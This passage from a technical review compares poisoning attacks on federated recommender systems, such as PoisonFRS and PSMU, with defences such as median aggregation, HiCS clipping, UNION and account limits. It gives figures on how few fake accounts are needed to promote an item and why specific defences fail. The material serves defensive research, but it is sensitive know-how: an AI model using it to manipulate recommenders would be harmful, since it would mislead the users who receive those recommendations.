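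The Steam evaluation ranked one held-out game per user against 100 random ones, so guessing would put it in the top five about 5% of the time. With no defence and no attack, the recommender's hit ratio, the share of users whose held-out game reached the top five, was 57%. With 3% of clients malicious, the hit ratio was about 4% under each of the per-item median, trimmed mean and Krum. The reported percentage losses imply that even without an attack, the median lowered the hit ratio to about 28% and Krum to about 25%. On film data, the median barely lowered it without an attack. The larger film dataset has about 270 interactions per film, while Steam has 22 per game.

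The number of honest contributors also matters for promotion attacks. Yin and colleagues used PoisonFRS to promote the least-rated item in each dataset, and let clients upload only their non-zero rows. On Steam, which has 3,753 users, they made 0.03% of accounts fake, or a single account. The target item reached the top five for 98% of users whether the server used the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. In a round when no honest client trains on the item, one fake account supplies all of the item's updates.

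Yan and colleagues found the median more effective against their subgroup attack. On film data, it weakened the attack when 0.1% to 0.2% of clients were malicious, but was ineffective at 1% and above. The median also made recommendations noticeably worse, so they suggest averaging the median update with a few nearby ones to recover some accuracy. This would not help with items for which most contributors are malicious.

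### What the privacy measures take away

Per-item medians, trimmed means and Krum all require the server to see which clients trained on an item and what each of them sent, but secure aggregation hides both.

Decoys interfere with these rules even when the server can see individual updates. If three clients have real updates for an item and 20 others upload decoys close to zero, the median is close to zero. To remove the decoys first, the server would have to distinguish them from real updates, which would defeat their purpose.

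Noise that clients add themselves is especially harmful to rare items. Suppose each user embedding has 64 entries and a length of 1, and each of 1,000 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry of every item. The noise in an item's total then has a length of about $0.01\sqrt{1000\times64}\approx2.5$. The honest signal for the obscure item is about 0.45, far smaller than the noise. An item that 300 similar users chose could have a signal of 150 or more, which the noise would hardly affect.

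### Clipping with sparsified updating

Yuan and colleagues designed a defence for this setting, hierarchical gradient clipping with sparsified updating (HiCS). It has four steps:

1. The server clips each client's item gradients to a total length of 1.
2. It adds them up by item in a memory bank, which carries over from round to round.
3. It takes the 10% of items with the longest accumulated gradients out of the bank and leaves the others to accumulate.
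4. It clips each selected item's gradient to the average length of the selected gradients, then updates those items.

With 3,706 films, the server updates about 371 per round. Suppose 60 compromised clients each use their full allowance on one film, giving it an accumulated gradient of length 60, while the other 370 selected films have gradients of length 2. The average is $(370\times2+60)/371\approx2.2$, so the target film moves by 2.2 instead of 60. With 600 compromised clients, it moves by 3.6, because the attackers' own gradient counts towards the average and raises the limit slightly.

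Yuan and colleagues tested the defences on MovieLens-1M and Amazon's digital music data, using a neural and a graph-based recommender on each. The PSMU attack started in the eighth round and promoted the least popular items. Clipping alone and the memory bank without the final clip each stopped the attack when 0.1% of clients were malicious, but failed at 1%. The full method kept the promoted items' exposure at zero even at 10%. It did not noticeably reduce hit ratios, and it improved them on the music data, where Yuan and colleagues think it reduced overfitting.

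An average hit ratio can hide losses on rare items. If honest clients add 0.1 per round to an item's accumulated gradient, and the total must reach 2 before the item is selected for an update, the item waits 20 rounds. The server then applies gradients that clients computed for older versions of the model.

HiCS did much worse when Yin and colleagues tested it against PoisonFRS, an attack that used fake accounts and was run without knowledge of the server's defence. With 0.03% of accounts fake, the target reached 98% of users on Steam, 70% on Yelp, 38% on MovieLens-10M and 99% on MovieLens-20M. Raising the share to 0.05% increased the MovieLens-10M figure to 99%. On Yelp, at that share, HiCS made the older FedRecAttack more effective, raising its exposure from 20% to 53%.

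The length of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. PoisonFRS ran for 250 rounds, while Yuan and colleagues' plots cover about 25. Like ordinary clipping, HiCS limits the size of each step but not the sum of the steps.

Other differences between the two teams' set-ups also affected the results. PSMU reached every user in Yuan and colleagues' undefended tests but none in Yin and colleagues', even when 10% of accounts in the Yelp dataset were fake. Yin and colleagues blame sparse data, but Yuan and colleagues' music dataset was sparser than Yelp. HiCS's perfect score against PSMU is therefore weak evidence that it would stop other attacks.

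*Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) adapts the same idea to recommenders without a central server. Each user's device clips the item gradients it receives from its neighbours, accumulates them, and then applies the largest. According to Mi and colleagues, malicious updates spread more easily in such networks. The defence requires devices to see their neighbours' gradients.

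### Sparsified clipping with secure aggregation

HiCS is easier to combine with secure aggregation than a median is, because only its first step uses individual updates. The memory bank and the final clip need only each item's total. Clients could clip their own updates and prove they had done so with RoFL, the system of zero-knowledge proofs by Lycklama and colleagues.

The proofs would require large uploads and long computation for a large catalogue. Scaling RoFL's measurements to 10,000 items with 64 numbers per embedding gives an upload of about 180 MB and 21 minutes of computing on the slower test machine. For the 9.3 million products mentioned earlier, the upload would be about 170 GB.

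RoFL's shortcut of checking a random sample of parameters gives little protection against promotion. An attacker needs to exceed the limit in only one row, which is 64 of the 640,000 parameters in the smaller catalogue. A check of 3,700 random parameters would miss all 64 about 69% of the time. The server would have to check every parameter or use a cryptographic method designed for sparse updates.

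### Keeping item embeddings spread out

Yu and colleagues proposed UNION as a defence against untargeted attacks, including their own ClusterAttack, which pulls item embeddings into clusters. UNION gives honest clients an extra training task. For each item in a user's history, the client moves the item's embedding closer to that of another item the user chose and further from those of 15 items the user did not choose. Across many clients, this spreads the embeddings more evenly.

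The server applies each client's gradient to a separate copy of the item table, then measures the average squared distance between pairs of items in a random sample of 500. If the clients' results fall into two distinct groups, it discards the updates from the smaller group. It then clips the remaining updates or applies Multi-Krum.

Yu and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M with 50 clients per round. The table gives the percentage of users whose held-out film ranked in their top five among all the films they had not watched. This percentage was 3.55% without an attack or a defence.

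| Defence | ClusterAttack, 1% malicious | ClusterAttack, 5% malicious | Attacker also does the extra task, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 1.95 | not tested |
| UNION and Multi-Krum | 3.38 | 3.29 | 3.53 |
| UNION and clipping | 3.45 | 3.35 | 3.57 |

The last column shows the results for an attacker who knows about UNION and tries to look honest by adding the extra task to the attack. This weakened the attack, because the task spreads item embeddings out while the attack pulls them together. But an attacker could choose a goal that does not conflict with the task. For example, rotating all the item embeddings together would leave the distances between them unchanged but give wrong scores to users whose own embeddings had not yet adjusted.

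UNION is also unlikely to detect a promotion attack. The target film has only a 13% chance of being among the 500 sampled, and even then it appears in 0.4% of the pairs, so the average hardly changes unless the attacker moves the target very far.

The extra task makes training more demanding. An average MovieLens-1M user has 166 films, so the client draws about 2,500 negatives and trains on roughly half the catalogue. As a useful side effect, many more honest clients train on each obscure film. But UNION does not work with secure aggregation, because the server has to inspect every client's gradients separately.

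### Penalties on the device

Zhang and colleagues found existing federated defences ineffective against PIECK, their attack based on popular items. They proposed a defence that adds two regularisation terms, or penalties, to honest clients' training. It works with secure aggregation because the server does not need to see individual updates, and it adds no data to the upload. However, compromised clients can leave the penalties out.

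Zhang and colleagues report that the penalties worked across several models, datasets and attacks. Yan and colleagues later tested the penalties and six other defences, including clipping, the median and Bulyan, against the subgroup attack on Steam. With 0.2% of clients malicious, the item still appeared in the top ten for everyone in the target group, whichever defence was used. Bulyan sometimes made the attack stronger because, according to Yan and colleagues, it removes sparse honest updates.

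### The defences compared

*Gradients as an Action* (2025) points out that communication is already a heavy load in federated recommenders with large catalogues, so the table includes the load each defence puts on the device. It assumes 10,000 items with 64 numbers each. The entries on rare items are mostly inferred from how the defences work, because the tests usually report average hit ratios.

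| Defence | Effect on promotion | Accuracy for rare items | Secure aggregation | Cost to the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping whole updates | Failed at 1% malicious clients | Little direct effect | Needs proofs | About 180 MB with proofs |
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum per item | Fails when attackers outnumber honest contributors | Can be poor without an attack | No | No extra upload |
| HiCS | Stopped PSMU but not PoisonFRS | Slower updates | First clip needs proofs | About 180 MB with proofs |
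| UNION | Unlikely to detect it | More honest clients train each item | No | More training and a larger upload |
| PIECK's penalties | Failed against the subgroup attack on Steam | Depends on the penalties' strength | Yes | Some extra training |
| Local noise | Can hide malicious updates | Noise can swamp the signal | Yes | Upload for the whole catalogue |

No defence in the table both protects reliably against promotion and adds little overhead when combined with secure aggregation. HiCS comes closest for a small catalogue, if the operator can accept the overhead of the proofs.

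### Checking accounts and recommendations

Operators can also make it harder for attackers to obtain clients. PoisonFRS needed 0.03% of accounts, which is 300 in a service with a million users. Requiring a genuine phone for each account, at the earlier price of \$25, would raise the cost of those 300 from almost nothing to \$7,500.

Limiting how often an account takes part would weaken attacks that depend on repetition. PoisonFRS sends updates in each of 250 rounds, and a limit of one update every 50 rounds would reduce this to five per account. A shop whose customers log in can enforce such a limit more easily than a service with anonymous phones. The limit also works with secure aggregation, which hides what clients send but not who takes part. Limiting how many items an account may update would be less useful, because in one of Yin and colleagues' tests a fake account updated only 83 items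 during the whole attack, close to the average of 76 for genuine accounts.

Before releasing a model, the operator can check which items it recommends. The server doesn't have the user embeddings, so it has to ask a sample of clients to compute their top-five lists with the new model. Each client sends a 1 for every item on its list and a 0 for every other item, and secure aggregation reveals only the totals.

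With 1,000 clients and 3,706 films, the average film appears on 1.3 recommendation lists. Yan and colleagues' subgroup attack would put its target film on about 50 lists, which is easy to spot if the film was on almost none before. A more precise attack that reached only 0.5% of users would put the film on five lists, so the operator would need more reports to distinguish the attack from chance. Genuine hits can rise just as quickly, so someone has to investigate each case.

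Compromised clients can lie in these reports, but if 0.1% of clients are compromised, a sample of 1,000 contains only one on average. The protocol must ensure that each reported number is 0 or 1, since a client could otherwise send −50 to hide the target. At RoFL's rates, proofs for 3,706 numbers would take roughly seven seconds on the slower machine and add about 1 MB.

The operator can also use PSMU's imaginary users to run a quick check without involving clients. Yuan and colleagues compared the ten items most commonly recommended to imaginary users with the ten most commonly recommended to real users. The overlap was equivalent to nine of the ten items on the film data and all ten on the music data. If an obscure product suddenly appears on many imaginary users' lists, real users are probably seeing it too. To detect an attack on a subgroup, the operator would also need imaginary users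 with more specific tastes, because random histories would seldom match the target group.

If an item fails these checks, the operator can restore its embedding from an earlier version without retraining the whole model. This may not fully undo the attack in a neural recommender, because the attackers could also have changed the shared network that computes the scores.
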